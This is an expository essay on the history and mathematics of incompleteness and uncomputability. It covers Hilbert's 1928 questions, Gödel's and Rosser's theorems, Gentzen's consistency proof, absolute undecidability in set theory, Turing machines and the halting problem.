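# Uncomputable functions and unprovable statements: how they differ and what each means for an agent

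## Hilbert's two questions, 1928

An uncomputable function is one whose values no single algorithm can work out for every input. An unprovable statement is one that cannot be derived from a given set of axioms, though it may still be true. Both ideas belong to mathematical logic and go back to two questions that the German mathematician David Hilbert and younger colleagues at the University of Göttingen pursued in the 1920s. Kurt Gödel answered one in 1931 by showing that there are true statements a formal system cannot prove, and Alan Turing answered the other in 1936 by showing that there are functions no algorithm can compute. Turing's answer concerns infinite families of questions, while Gödel's concerns one statement and one set of axioms, though people often confuse the two.

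The first question is whether a given set of axioms for the whole numbers is complete, meaning that every statement about whole numbers can be either proved or refuted from those axioms. Hilbert included it in a list of five open problems in *Probleme der Grundlegung der Mathematik*, his address to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna in September 1928. He listed it twice, in slightly different words. In one version, adding to the axioms any formula of number theory that they do not prove must produce a contradiction. This amounts to completeness because the axioms prove the negation of any formula that contradicts them.

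The second question, known as the decision problem or *Entscheidungsproblem*, is whether a mechanical procedure can take any statement and report, after finitely many steps, whether it follows from the axioms. Mancosu and Zach (2015), in *Heinrich Behmann's 1921 lecture on the decision problem*, think the German word may have had its first public use in May 1921, when Behmann, a former doctoral student of Hilbert's, spoke to the Göttingen Mathematical Society. Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann then stated the problem in their 1928 logic textbook. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, they worded it in terms of "universally valid" formulas, which are true under every interpretation of their symbols, while Turing later used provable formulas instead. The two versions are equivalent because, as Gödel showed in 1929, the valid formulas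 of basic logic are exactly the provable ones. A procedure for deciding validity would also work for any finite list of axioms, since a statement S follows from axioms A exactly when "if A, then S" is valid.

Mancosu and Zach write that Hilbert named the decision problem at Bologna as one of the main open problems. But in the printed address he mentions it only in passing, in a remark about a special case that Behmann had solved. So 1928 is a fair date for both questions, but only one of them can be traced to the Bologna address.

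### Why Hilbert expected a yes

In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond told a meeting of German scientists that some riddles of the material world would never be solved, which he expressed with the Latin word *ignorabimus*, "we shall not know". Hilbert replied in a lecture in Paris in 1900 that in mathematics there is no ignorabimus. Smith's *David Hilbert's Radio Address* reprints the full passage, in which Hilbert qualified this claim. He counted a proof of impossibility, such as the proof that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, as a way of settling a problem. He also conceded that the belief in universal solvability was one that "no one has as yet supported by a proof".

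Bertrand Russell's paradox became public in 1902. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself exactly if it is not. Informal set theory, on which mathematicians had built a good deal, was therefore contradictory. *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (Glasman, 2026) traces how Hilbert came to demand, in addition to axioms that avoided the known contradictions, a proof that no contradiction could ever follow from them. A decision method would also have met this demand, because running it on the statement 0 = 1 would have shown whether the axioms were consistent.

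### Functions, algorithms and families of questions

A function assigns exactly one output to each input. Squaring is a function, and so is the rule that assigns 1 to every prime number and 0 to every other whole number. An algorithm, or program, is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow. Here is one for the primes. Given a whole number n, print 0 if n is below 2. Otherwise, divide n by each whole number from 2 to n − 1, then print 0 if any division comes out even, with no remainder, and 1 if every division leaves a remainder. This algorithm gives the right output for every n, so the function is computable. A function is uncomputable if no algorithm gives the right output for every input.

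The prime function amounts to an infinite family of yes-or-no questions: is 2 prime, is 3 prime, is 4 prime, and so on. Such a family is called a decision problem, and it is decidable if one algorithm answers every question in it correctly. Poonen (2012) points out in *Undecidable Problems* that a single question cannot be undecidable in this sense. For example, the digits of π either contain a million sevens in a row or they don't, so either a program that prints "yes" and stops or one that prints "no" and stops is a correct algorithm for that question, even if nobody knows which. Any finite set of questions is also decidable, because a program can contain a table of the answers. Whether an algorithm exists is a substantial question only when one finite program must answer infinitely many questions.

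Being listable is a weaker condition than having such an algorithm. A set is listable if some program, left running forever, prints its members one by one. For example, a program can list the polynomial equations, such as x² + y² = 25, that have a solution in whole numbers. It works in rounds. In round N it takes the first N equations, tries every combination of whole numbers from −N to N in each, and prints the equations that come out true. Every solvable equation is eventually printed, and an unsolvable one never is. But if an equation hasn't been printed yet, it could still have a solution that a later round will find. A listing program will therefore eventually confirm any member of the set, but it provides no reliable way to rule out a non-member.

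### Formal systems and proofs

A formal system is a listable set of axioms together with mechanical rules of proof. A small piece of arithmetic is enough to see one at work. Write s(x) for the number after x, so that 1 is s(0) and 2 is s(s(0)). Two axioms govern addition:

- x + 0 = x
- x + s(y) = s(x + y)

To prove that 1 + 1 = 2, we start from s(0) + s(0). The second axiom turns this into s(s(0) + 0). The first axiom turns the inner sum into s(0), leaving s(s(0)), which is 2. No step requires knowing what addition is. Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard system for the whole numbers, adds axioms for multiplication, some basic facts about s, and the principle of induction. By induction, if a property holds for 0, and holds for the next number whenever it holds for a given number, then it holds for every number.

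A proof, in general, is a finite sequence of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A system proves a statement when the statement is the last line of some proof, and refutes it when it proves the negation. Checking a proof is mechanical for this reason. The checker takes each line in turn and compares it with the axioms and with what the rules allow, and the job ends when the lines run out. (If the axioms come only as a list, the proof can note where on the list each one stands, and the checker runs the list that far.)

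Finding a proof is a different kind of work. In the 1921 lecture, which Mancosu and Zach print in translation, Behmann compared the rules of logic to those of chess, saying that they lay down "only what one may do, and not what one should do". A mathematician who finds a proof has certainty, but one who looks and fails has learned very little, because the statement may have no proof or one slightly longer than any tried so far. Behmann's decision problem was the demand for rules that determine every step, "an elimination of thinking in favor of mechanical calculation".

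A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements. A sound system is always consistent, since a statement and its negation are never both true, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, the single axiom "there are exactly ten things" leads to no contradiction, but it is false of the whole numbers. A system is complete if it proves or refutes every statement in its language. A statement is independent of a system if the system neither proves nor refutes it.

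Without induction, the two addition axioms prove every particular case of x + y = y + x, such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, but they neither prove nor refute the general law that it holds for all x and y. The law is therefore independent of those axioms, though it is true and PA proves it. So "unprovable" always means unprovable in a particular system, and a stronger system may prove the statement. A theorem is strictly a statement with a proof, so the phrase "unprovable theorem" is a loose way to describe a true statement that a particular system cannot prove.

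### Listing every proof

A simple procedure connects the two questions. Suppose a system is complete and consistent, and someone wants to know whether it proves a statement S. They can go through all finite strings of the system's symbols, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and check whether each string is a proof. If they find a proof whose last line is S, they stop and answer yes. If the last line is the negation of S, they stop and answer no.

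Completeness guarantees that the search ends, because either S or its negation has a proof and the search eventually reaches every finite string. Consistency guarantees that the answer is correct, because a proof of the negation rules out a proof of S. If the system is also sound, the procedure sorts true statements from false ones. So if the answer to Hilbert's first question had been yes for a consistent system, the answer to the second would have been yes for that system too.

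Searching through every string of symbols for a proof is hopeless in practice. With fifty symbols there are roughly 10^170 strings of length one hundred, and interesting proofs are much longer than that. But the decision problem was only whether a procedure exists, so a slow one would still count. Incompleteness rules out this search because it runs forever on an independent statement, and its progress gives no way to tell whether the statement is independent or a proof is just far off.

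The dependence goes only one way, because a system can have a decision method without being complete. Propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", has an obvious decision method, which is to try every combination of true and false for a formula's basic sentences and see whether the formula always comes out true. In 1918 Paul Bernays, Hilbert's assistant, proved that the formulas that pass this test are exactly the provable ones. But the formula p, which stands for any sentence, can be neither proved nor refuted, so the system is decidable and incomplete. Logicians also call it complete in another sense, that its rules prove every valid formula, but Hilbert's question about number theory used the stricter sense, that every statement can be proved or refuted. An incomplete arithmetic might likewise have had a decision method that sorted statements into provable, refutable and neither.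 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max Newman, Turing's mentor at Cambridge, later recalled that this possibility was still open after 1931.

### Partial successes and doubts

By 1928 some results supported Hilbert's optimism. Behmann's lecture announced a decision method for statements about properties of single objects, such as "if everything red is round, and something is red, then something is round". Behmann's procedure was laborious, but Hilbert soon outlined an easier one. Two properties divide objects into four kinds: red and round, red only, round only, and neither. If a statement about two properties has a counterexample, it has one with at most four objects, so a machine can decide the statement by checking every case up to that size. With k properties, the bound is 2 to the power k.

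The method can fail once formulas include relations such as "greater than". Suppose that everything has something greater than it, that nothing is greater than itself, and that if a is greater than b and b is greater than c, then a is greater than c. Only an infinite collection satisfies all three conditions, so checking finite cases will never find one. Bernays, Moses Schönfinkel, Ackermann and the Cambridge logician Frank Ramsey found methods for several restricted patterns of formula containing relations. Hilbert and Ackermann wrote of moving closer to the solution but also called the general problem difficult.

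The expectation of completeness had a different source. Hilbert remarked at Bologna that people generally asserted that number theory was complete, on the grounds that any two structures that satisfy its axioms are copies of each other. If so, a statement true in one structure is true in all of them, and the axioms determine whether each statement is true. Hilbert objected that this argument did not meet the strict finite standard required of proofs about proofs. The argument also has a gap, because even if the axioms determine which statements are true, the rules of proof may not be enough to prove them all. Hilbert admitted that for logic in general, only trial and error supported the belief that the rules were sufficient.

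Hilbert was bolder about consistency. He told the congress that Ackermann and John von Neumann had already proved the arithmetic of the whole numbers consistent, including induction. His evidence was weaker than this claim suggested. Zach notes in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* that von Neumann's proof covered a system without induction. For induction, Hilbert relied on a newer argument by Ackermann that the Göttingen group believed to be correct.

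Not everyone expected the answer to be yes. L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who led the opposition to Hilbert, rejected the belief that every problem has a solution, which Glasman reports his camp called "Hilbert's dogma". Some in Hilbert's own circle also doubted that the decision problem could be solved. Behmann had said that a solution would turn all of mathematics into "one enormous triviality", and several people took this as a reason to think that there was none. Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's, wrote in 1927 that nobody would ever find a decision method. G. H. Hardy told a Cambridge audience in 1928 that the absence of one was very fortunate, since mathematicians would otherwise have nothing left to do. These were more hopes than arguments. Von Neumann, who shared the suspicion, admitted that he had no clue how to prove a solution impossible. In hindsight, one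 difficulty was that such a proof requires an exact definition of a method, which nobody could give in 1928. A positive answer would not have required a definition, because producing a decision method is enough to show that one exists, and everybody recognises a recipe when they see it.

### One word for two limits

The German verb *entscheiden*, "to decide", was used for both of Hilbert's questions. It appears in the German name of the decision problem, and the title of Gödel's 1931 paper uses "undecidable" for single statements that a system neither proves nor refutes. The English word "undecidable" has the same two senses, and Poonen gives an example of each. In one sense, a single statement is undecidable relative to a particular system. The continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite size lies strictly between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, is undecidable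 in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, if ZFC is consistent. In the other sense, which doesn't refer to axioms, a problem covering infinitely many cases is undecidable because no algorithm gets every case right. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that this is true of the problem of telling which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions.

From here on, "undecidable" applies only to families of questions that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. A single statement that a system can neither prove nor refute is called "independent" of that system.

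An agent here is anything that forms beliefs and chooses actions by a definite procedure. It can ask what it will do, which is a question about a procedure's output, and whether its reasoning is sound, which is a question about whether what it proves is true.

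## 1931: true statements that a formal system cannot prove

On 7 September 1930, during a discussion at a conference in Königsberg, Kurt Gödel remarked that he had a negative answer to Hilbert's question about completeness. Von Neumann was in the audience and saw the importance of this at once. On 20 November he wrote to Gödel with a corollary he had found, that a consistent formal system of the kind Gödel had studied cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel had already found the corollary himself and submitted the paper containing it, which appeared in January 1931.

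Gödel had set out to help Hilbert by proving the theory of the real numbers consistent using arithmetic alone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. For this he needed to define, within arithmetic, which arithmetical statements are true. He found that no such definition exists, because it would yield a statement that is true exactly when it is false. But "provable" can be defined in arithmetic, so the provable statements and the true ones cannot be the same. If the axioms prove only truths, they must therefore miss some. This argument gives no example of a missed truth, and it relies on the notion of truth, which some of the philosophers around Gödel in Vienna distrusted. His published proof gives an example and does not rely on that notion.

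The paper deals with one system, a version of the *Principia Mathematica* of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, but the argument works for any formal system T that contains a few basic facts about addition and multiplication. Both operations are necessary, because Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the arithmetic of addition alone is complete. The fully general theorem required an exact definition of an algorithm, which came in 1936. That definition also made it possible to prove incompleteness a second way, using the question of which programs eventually stop.

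### Statements as numbers

Formulas in a system of arithmetic are about numbers. To let them refer to formulas as well, Gödel's *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* gives each basic sign a number: 1 for 0, 3 for S ("the number after"), 5 for "not", 11 and 13 for the two brackets, and so on. The code of a string of signs is a product of primes: 2 raised to the number of the first sign, times 3 raised to the number of the second, times 5 raised to the number of the third, and so on. The string S0, which is the system's name for 1, gets the code 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Since a whole number breaks into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the string from its code. Even 0 = 0, which takes sixteen signs in Gödel's system when written without abbreviations, has a code with more than a thousand digits. Proofs are sequences of formulas, so they get codes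 by the same method.

Checking a proof is mechanical, so a calculation can determine whether m is the code of a proof of the statement with code n. Gödel showed how to express any such calculation as a formula with addition, multiplication and logical symbols. The formula for this calculation is Prf(m, n). If m codes a proof of statement n, T proves Prf(m, n); otherwise, T proves its negation. "Statement n is provable in T" becomes "there is a number x such that Prf(x, n)", or Prov(n) for short.

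Unlike with Prf, T may be unable to disprove a false instance of Prov. If T proves A, some number codes the proof, T can verify that it does, and so T proves Prov(⌜A⌝), where ⌜A⌝ is the code of A. But if T does not prove A, establishing this in T would require ruling out every number as the code of a proof of A, and there may be no finite proof that does so.

### The diagonal lemma

The next step is to construct a statement equivalent to a claim about its own code. By the diagonal lemma, for every formula A(x) there is a statement D such that T proves "D if and only if A(⌜D⌝)".

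The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the full proof, which is short. Take a formula with one free variable, whose code is m, and replace the variable with the number n. Let sub(m, n) be the code of the resulting formula. This code can be computed mechanically from m and n, so arithmetic can express it. Now let B(x) be the formula "A holds of sub(x, x)", and let k be the code of B(x). Let D be B(k), which is the statement "A holds of sub(k, k)". Since sub(k, k) is the code of the formula we get by replacing x with k in B(x), it is the code of D. So D holds exactly when A holds of the code of D, and T can prove this because the only fact it needs is the value of sub(k, k).

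Gödel proved this only for unprovability, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated the general lemma in 1934. Applied to the formula "not Prov(x)", it yields a statement G for which T proves

G if and only if not Prov(⌜G⌝).

G is an ordinary, if gigantic, statement about numbers, built by a definite recipe. The formula that the recipe picks out turns out to be G itself. People therefore often describe G as a statement that asserts its own unprovability, but the construction involves no vicious circle.

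### Why T can neither prove nor refute G

Suppose T proves G. Then T also proves Prov(⌜G⌝), because it can verify the proof. But T proves "not Prov(⌜G⌝)" too, since this follows from G and the equivalence above. So T proves a statement and its negation. If T is consistent, then, it does not prove G. G is true exactly when T does not prove it, so in that case G is true.

Now suppose T refutes G. By the equivalence, T proves Prov(⌜G⌝), which states that some number codes a proof of G. If T is consistent, no such number exists, and T can prove of 0, 1, 2 and every other number individually that it does not code a proof of G. This is bad, but it is not a contradiction. A proof has finitely many lines, so it can use only finitely many of these denials, and they are consistent with the claim that some other number codes a proof of G.

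So Gödel had to assume more than consistency. It is enough to assume 1-consistency, which means that T never proves a false statement of the form "some number passes this mechanical check". A sound system is always 1-consistent, but a consistent system may not be.

J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by replacing G with a statement R. T proves that R holds if and only if, for every proof of R, there is a proof of not-R with a smaller code. The diagonal lemma provides R just as it provided G.

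Suppose T is consistent and proves R, by a proof with code n. Then there is no proof of not-R, and T can prove, by checking each case, that no number below n codes one. So T proves that this proof of R has no proof of not-R with a smaller code, which by the equivalence refutes R, making T inconsistent. Suppose instead that T is consistent and refutes R, by a proof with code n. Then there is no proof of R, and T can prove, by checking each case, that no number up to n codes one. Any proof of R would therefore have a code above n, and n codes a proof of not-R. By the equivalence, T proves R, and again T is inconsistent. Because Rosser's sentence compares codes, the search stops at n, whereas in Gödel's argument it was infinite.

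### Consistency

Let Con(T) be the statement "not Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝)". An inconsistent system proves everything, so T is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. The first half of the argument about G established that if T is consistent, T does not prove G. This is itself a fact about numbers, and the reasoning behind it is elementary enough for T to carry out, provided T includes some induction. Three properties of Prov are sufficient:

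- If T proves A, then T proves Prov(⌜A⌝).
- T proves "if Prov(⌜A⌝), then Prov(⌜Prov(⌜A⌝)⌝)".
- T proves "if Prov(⌜if A then B⌝) and Prov(⌜A⌝), then Prov(⌜B⌝)".

The diagonal lemma says that T proves "if G, then not Prov(⌜G⌝)". By the first and third properties, T proves that if G is provable, so is "not Prov(⌜G⌝)". By the second, T proves that if G is provable, so is "Prov(⌜G⌝)". Putting these together, T proves that if G is provable, T proves a statement along with its negation, and therefore 0 = 1. Turned around, this is "if Con(T), then not Prov(⌜G⌝)", or simply

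if Con(T), then G.

If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, and a consistent T does not prove G. So a consistent T does not prove Con(T). This is the second incompleteness theorem. Gödel only sketched this argument, and the sequel he promised never appeared. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939.

Hilbert wanted a proof of Con(T) by simple, finite methods that no one could doubt. A proof inside T would not have been reassuring by itself, since an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. If T includes the finite methods Hilbert had in mind, they cannot prove Con(T), because T cannot. However, Gödel wrote in 1931 that there might be finite proofs that his system could not express.

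The second theorem, unlike the first, depends on how one writes the consistency statement. Suppose, as Rosser did, that a statement counts as "proved" only if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code refutes it. If T is consistent, this does not change which statements count as proved. But T can now show that 0 = 1 is not among them, because it has a proof that 0 ≠ 1 and can check that no smaller number codes a proof of 0 = 1. *In Memoriam* (2017), an obituary of the logician Solomon Feferman, recounts how he noticed in the 1950s that the description of the axioms also matters, since two descriptions of the same infinite set can give consistency statements that are not equivalent. Feferman's version of the theorem, published in 1960, allows only descriptions that amount to a listing of the axioms.

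The theorem gives an example of the strange systems that Gödel's first proof had to exclude. If T is consistent, then adding the axiom "not Con(T)" to it produces another consistent system, because T does not prove Con(T). The new system is unsound, because it proves that some number codes a contradiction in T when no number does. Since it contains T, it also proves itself inconsistent, and so refutes its own version of G.

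### Unprovable from which axioms?

In *Provenly Unprovable*, published in the *London Review of Books*, Feferman (2006) counted the popular belief that there are mathematical truths "which can never be proved" among the misconceptions about Gödel's theorem. For every consistent system of the right kind, there is a true statement that the system does not prove. This does not imply that there is a true statement that no system proves, just as everyone having a mother does not imply that one person is everyone's mother.

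For example, if Con(T) is added to T as an axiom, G follows in one step from "if Con(T), then G". More generally, any statement is provable in a system that has it as an axiom, so no statement is unprovable in every formal system unless one restricts which systems count. Requiring the systems to be consistent or even sound does not help, because adding a true statement to PA gives a sound system. Only a restriction to axioms that people have good reason to believe could leave a true statement unprovable in every system that counts.

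We have such a reason for Con(T). Koellner (2009), in *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability*, calls this kind of incompleteness benign, because whatever justifies accepting PA also justifies accepting Con(PA). Even a sceptic about PA who grants that Con(PA) is independent of it must grant that Con(PA) is true, since an inconsistent PA would prove every statement, including Con(PA). Similarly, a proof that PA can't refute a statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical check" also proves that the statement is true. If it were false, some number would fail the check, and PA could refute the statement by carrying out the calculation.

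Adding Con(T) does not complete the system, though, because the enlarged system does not prove its own consistency statement. The same is true of any consistent system reached by adding a listable set of axioms. One can also take larger steps by adding higher types of object. Second-order arithmetic, which adds sets of whole numbers, proves Con(PA). Third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets and proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and so on. In a 1931 footnote, Gödel attributed incompleteness to the fact that one can keep forming higher types without end, while any one formal system stops somewhere.

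### Gentzen's proof that arithmetic is consistent

Gerhard Gentzen, who worked with Hilbert's group in Göttingen, proved Con(PA) in 1936 without moving to higher types. He used ordinals, which extend the whole numbers into the infinite. The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω + ω, ω², ω^ω, and towers of exponents of every finite height. The first ordinal above all of those towers is ε₀.

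In outline, Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA and described a way to turn any proof of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this step would produce a sequence of ordinals that decreases forever. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals must stop, so PA has no proof of a contradiction.

Everything in this argument is elementary except the principle that no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever. By the second theorem, PA cannot prove that principle, although it can prove the corresponding principle for each ordinal smaller than ε₀. Gentzen's proof therefore goes beyond PA in this one principle but otherwise uses much less induction than PA allows. Whether the proof gives someone a reason to believe that PA is consistent depends on whether they accept the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even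 mathematicians who reject much of set theory can accept induction along concrete orderings like this one. Someone who seriously doubted PA might also doubt the principle, but their doubt would then concern one definite principle instead of the whole system.

The same ordinals also settle a question about whole numbers that doesn't involve codes or proofs. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents also written in base 2. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the second changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it also reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than a hundred million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that this theorem cannot be proved in PA.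 Mathematicians had accepted the theorem for nearly forty years by then, so a statement can be unprovable in PA and still have an accepted proof.

### Chains of stronger systems

Since each consistency statement is a reasonable axiom, it is natural to add them all. The first step adds PA's consistency statement to PA, and each later step adds the consistency statement of the system just built. The union of these systems, called stage ω, is still a formal system whose axioms a program can list. It does not prove its own consistency, so one can add that statement too, reaching stage ω + 1, and continue through the ordinals.

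Turing studied such chains in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He proved that if every number passes a given mechanical check, then some chain of this kind proves this fact by stage ω + 1, which at first looks like a way around incompleteness.

The consistency statement for stage ω has to refer to a program that lists the axioms, and many programs list the same ones. A simplified version of Turing's construction shows why this is a problem. Let S be the statement that every number passes the check. Suppose a program lists the axioms of stage ω and, after each axiom, tests one more number. If a number fails, the program adds 0 = 1 to the list. If S is true, the program lists exactly the right axioms. But PA can prove that if S is false, the listed system is inconsistent. PA can therefore prove that the system's consistency implies S, so adding the consistency statement as an axiom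 is much the same as adding S. Nobody could know that the program correctly describes stage ω without already knowing S.

Feferman extended the result in 1962 to every true statement of arithmetic. At each stage he added a principle stronger than consistency: roughly, if the system proves A(n) for each number n, then A(n) is true for all n. Each true statement then has a chain that proves it, but the difficulty is again choosing that chain. If a program could list the good choices, it could also list everything that the good chains prove. That would give a sound and complete formal system for arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The chains also don't get very far if each step must be justified by earlier stages. Feferman worked out a controlled process of this kind, and logicians call its outcome predicative analysis. Koellner points out that second-order arithmetic proves the whole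 of it consistent.

### Could a truth be absolutely unprovable?

There may be statements that no justified axioms would ever settle. Gödel argued for a conditional version of this claim in a lecture at Brown University on 26 December 1951, and Koellner (2018) reconstructs his argument in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*.

Suppose a formal system proves exactly the statements that an idealised human mathematician could prove, with unlimited time and no mistakes. That system is sound, because the mathematician proves only truths. By the first theorem, some true statement of arithmetic is independent of it, so the mathematician can neither prove nor refute that statement. Therefore, either no formal system proves exactly what the human mind can prove, or there are arithmetical problems that the human mind can never solve. Gödel thought the theorems allowed both to be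 true. He believed the first and was inclined to deny the second, but he did not claim to have proved either, unlike some later writers who argued from his theorems that the mind is not a machine.

The argument does not identify any absolutely unprovable truth, and it is hard to see how an argument could. Anyone who showed that a particular statement was both true and beyond all proof would have proved it. The candidates that people discuss are therefore statements whose truth is itself in question, and they come from set theory. Koellner examines three:

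- The continuum hypothesis. Gödel proved one half of its independence from ZFC in 1938, that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen proved the other half in 1963.
- The statement that every set is constructible, which means that it appears in a hierarchy Gödel defined, where each level contains only the sets that a formula can define from the levels below. In 1939 Gödel thought it very plausible that no justified axioms would settle this.
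- The statement that all projective sets, a family of fairly simple sets of real numbers, have a well-defined size in the sense of Lebesgue measure. Nikolai Luzin wrote in 1925 that "one will never know whether it holds".

Independence does not show that any of these statements is true, as it does for Con(PA). But by 1946 Gödel had become more hopeful, and he suggested that ZFC together with true axioms about the existence of very large infinite sets, now known as large cardinal axioms, might settle every question in set theory. Such axioms do settle two of the three candidates. Dana Scott showed in 1961 that one of them implies that some sets are not constructible, and in the 1980s Donald Martin, John Steel and Hugh Woodin derived Luzin's statement from stronger ones. The third candidate is the continuum hypothesis, and the method behind a result Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay published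 in 1967 shows that none of the familiar large cardinal axioms can settle it.

How much this counts against absolute unprovability depends on whether large cardinal axioms are justified. Koellner argues that they are, partly because they organise many results about sets of real numbers, and partly because some of their consequences were later proved in ZFC. This reasoning is closer to how physicists support a theory than to an appeal to self-evidence, and not every logician accepts it. Koellner also notes that finding one good axiom that proves a statement is enough to show that it is not absolutely unprovable, while showing that it is would require an account of everything that could ever count as a good reason for an axiom. Nobody has such an account, and Koellner concludes that there is currently no good argument for calling any particular statement absolutely unprovable.

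In *What is Absolute Undecidability?*, Clarke-Doane questions the notion itself. Philosophers who call the continuum hypothesis absolutely undecidable usually want to contrast it with the ordinary axioms of mathematics. Independence alone can't explain the contrast, because an axiom that does not follow from the other axioms is also independent of them. Feferman called the hypothesis "inherently vague" and doubted that there was a fact to find. If he was right, it is not definitely true, so it can't be an unprovable truth.

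## 1936: functions that no algorithm can compute

Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) provided the exact definition of an algorithm that nobody could give in 1928. At the time, a "computer" was a person who calculated by rote, and businesses and government offices employed thousands of them. Turing asked what such a person could do with pencil, paper and fixed instructions.

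### Turing's machine

A Turing machine has an endless paper tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol, and a scanner that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table lists what to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. In the modern version, the machine stops if the table has no entry for the current combination. The table is the machine's program. This one has two entries:

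- In state A, on a blank square: print 0, move right, enter state B.
- In state B, on a blank square: print 1, move right, enter state A.

The machine starts in state A on a blank tape and prints 010101… forever. Turing's first example prints the same sequence but uses four states, because he kept every second square free for rough notes.

Turing argued for the definition by considering what a clerk can do. A clerk can use only finitely many symbols, because in an infinite collection some would look almost identical. A clerk also can't take in much at a glance, since most people have to count the digits to tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999. Turing assumed for similar reasons that only finitely many states of mind matter. For readers who doubted that a machine's state could stand in for a state of mind, he imagined a clerk who does one step at a sitting, leaves a note explaining how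 to continue, and forgets everything. The note and the symbols on the paper then determine the next step, so the argument no longer relies on states of mind.

The claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following fixed rules is now called the Church–Turing thesis. Alonzo Church, at Princeton, had published an equivalent claim a few months earlier, using a system of repeated substitutions called the lambda calculus. The thesis is not a theorem, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the usual evidence for it is that every exact definition anyone has proposed picks out the same functions. The logician Georg Kreisel objected that the definitions might all share one systematic error. An earlier candidate for everything calculable, the "primitive recursive"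 functions, had proved too narrow in the 1920s, when Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function that was not among them. Turing's analysis of the clerk is the better argument, because it starts from what calculating involves. It also persuaded Gödel, who had found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory".

If the thesis is right, no program in any language can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. This limit also does not depend on which axioms one chooses. Moving to a formal system with higher types of object makes new statements provable, but Gödel observed in 1936 that it adds no new computable functions. Ten years later he called Turing's definition of computability "absolute", in contrast to provability, which can be defined only relative to a given system.

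The thesis is about what a person can compute by following rules. Whether a physical device could compute more is a separate question, which Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, partly answered in 1980. He proved that no device meeting four general conditions can compute more than a Turing machine. He meant the conditions to cover discrete, deterministic machines.

### More functions than programs

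A program is a finite text, so one can list all programs, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. Turing instead turned each machine's table into a whole number. His machine that prints 010101… has the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. He also designed a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and carries out that machine's steps. Programs can therefore take other programs as input.

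No list can contain every function, even if we consider only those that assign 0 or 1 to each whole number. Suppose someone offers a list f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. The table shows how it might begin.

| | input 0 | input 1 | input 2 | input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f₁ | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| f₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

Swapping every 0 and 1 on the diagonal gives a function d with d(n) = 1 − fₙ(n), which here begins 1, 0, 1, 0. It differs from every fₙ on input n, so it is not on the list. This argument, due to Georg Cantor, works for any list, so no list contains every function. Since all programs can be put in a list, some functions have no program.

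Almost all functions have no algorithm that computes them. If the uncomputable functions also fitted in a list, alternating between that list and the list of computable functions would list every function, which is impossible. Similarly, Post (1944) pointed out in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* that there are only as many listable sets as whole numbers, so most sets of whole numbers are not even listable.

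Counting gives no example of an uncomputable function, and it seems to lead to a paradox. Let d(n) be the result of running program n on input n and swapping 0 and 1. The function d differs from every computable function, yet its definition looks like an algorithm for computing it. Turing considered a version of this argument and found the mistake. Some programs run forever without giving an output, and if program n does so on input n, the calculation of d(n) never finishes. If an algorithm could first remove these programs from the list, d would be computable and yet differ from every computable function, which is a contradiction. Therefore no algorithm can identify these programs.

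### The halting problem

The halting problem is the family of questions "does program p, run on input x, ever stop?" Suppose that a program called *halts* takes any p and x and always returns the correct answer, yes or no. Then anyone can write this program:

```
opposite(p):
    if halts(p, p) is yes, loop forever
    if halts(p, p) is no, stop
```

The expression *halts(p, p)* refers to running p on its own text. This is unusual but harmless, since a program that counts the letters in a text can count its own letters too.

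We can now run *opposite* on its own text. If *halts* returns yes for this case, *opposite* loops forever, so the correct answer is no. If *halts* returns no, *opposite* stops, so the correct answer is yes. Either way, *halts* is wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right. So no such program exists, and the halting problem is undecidable.

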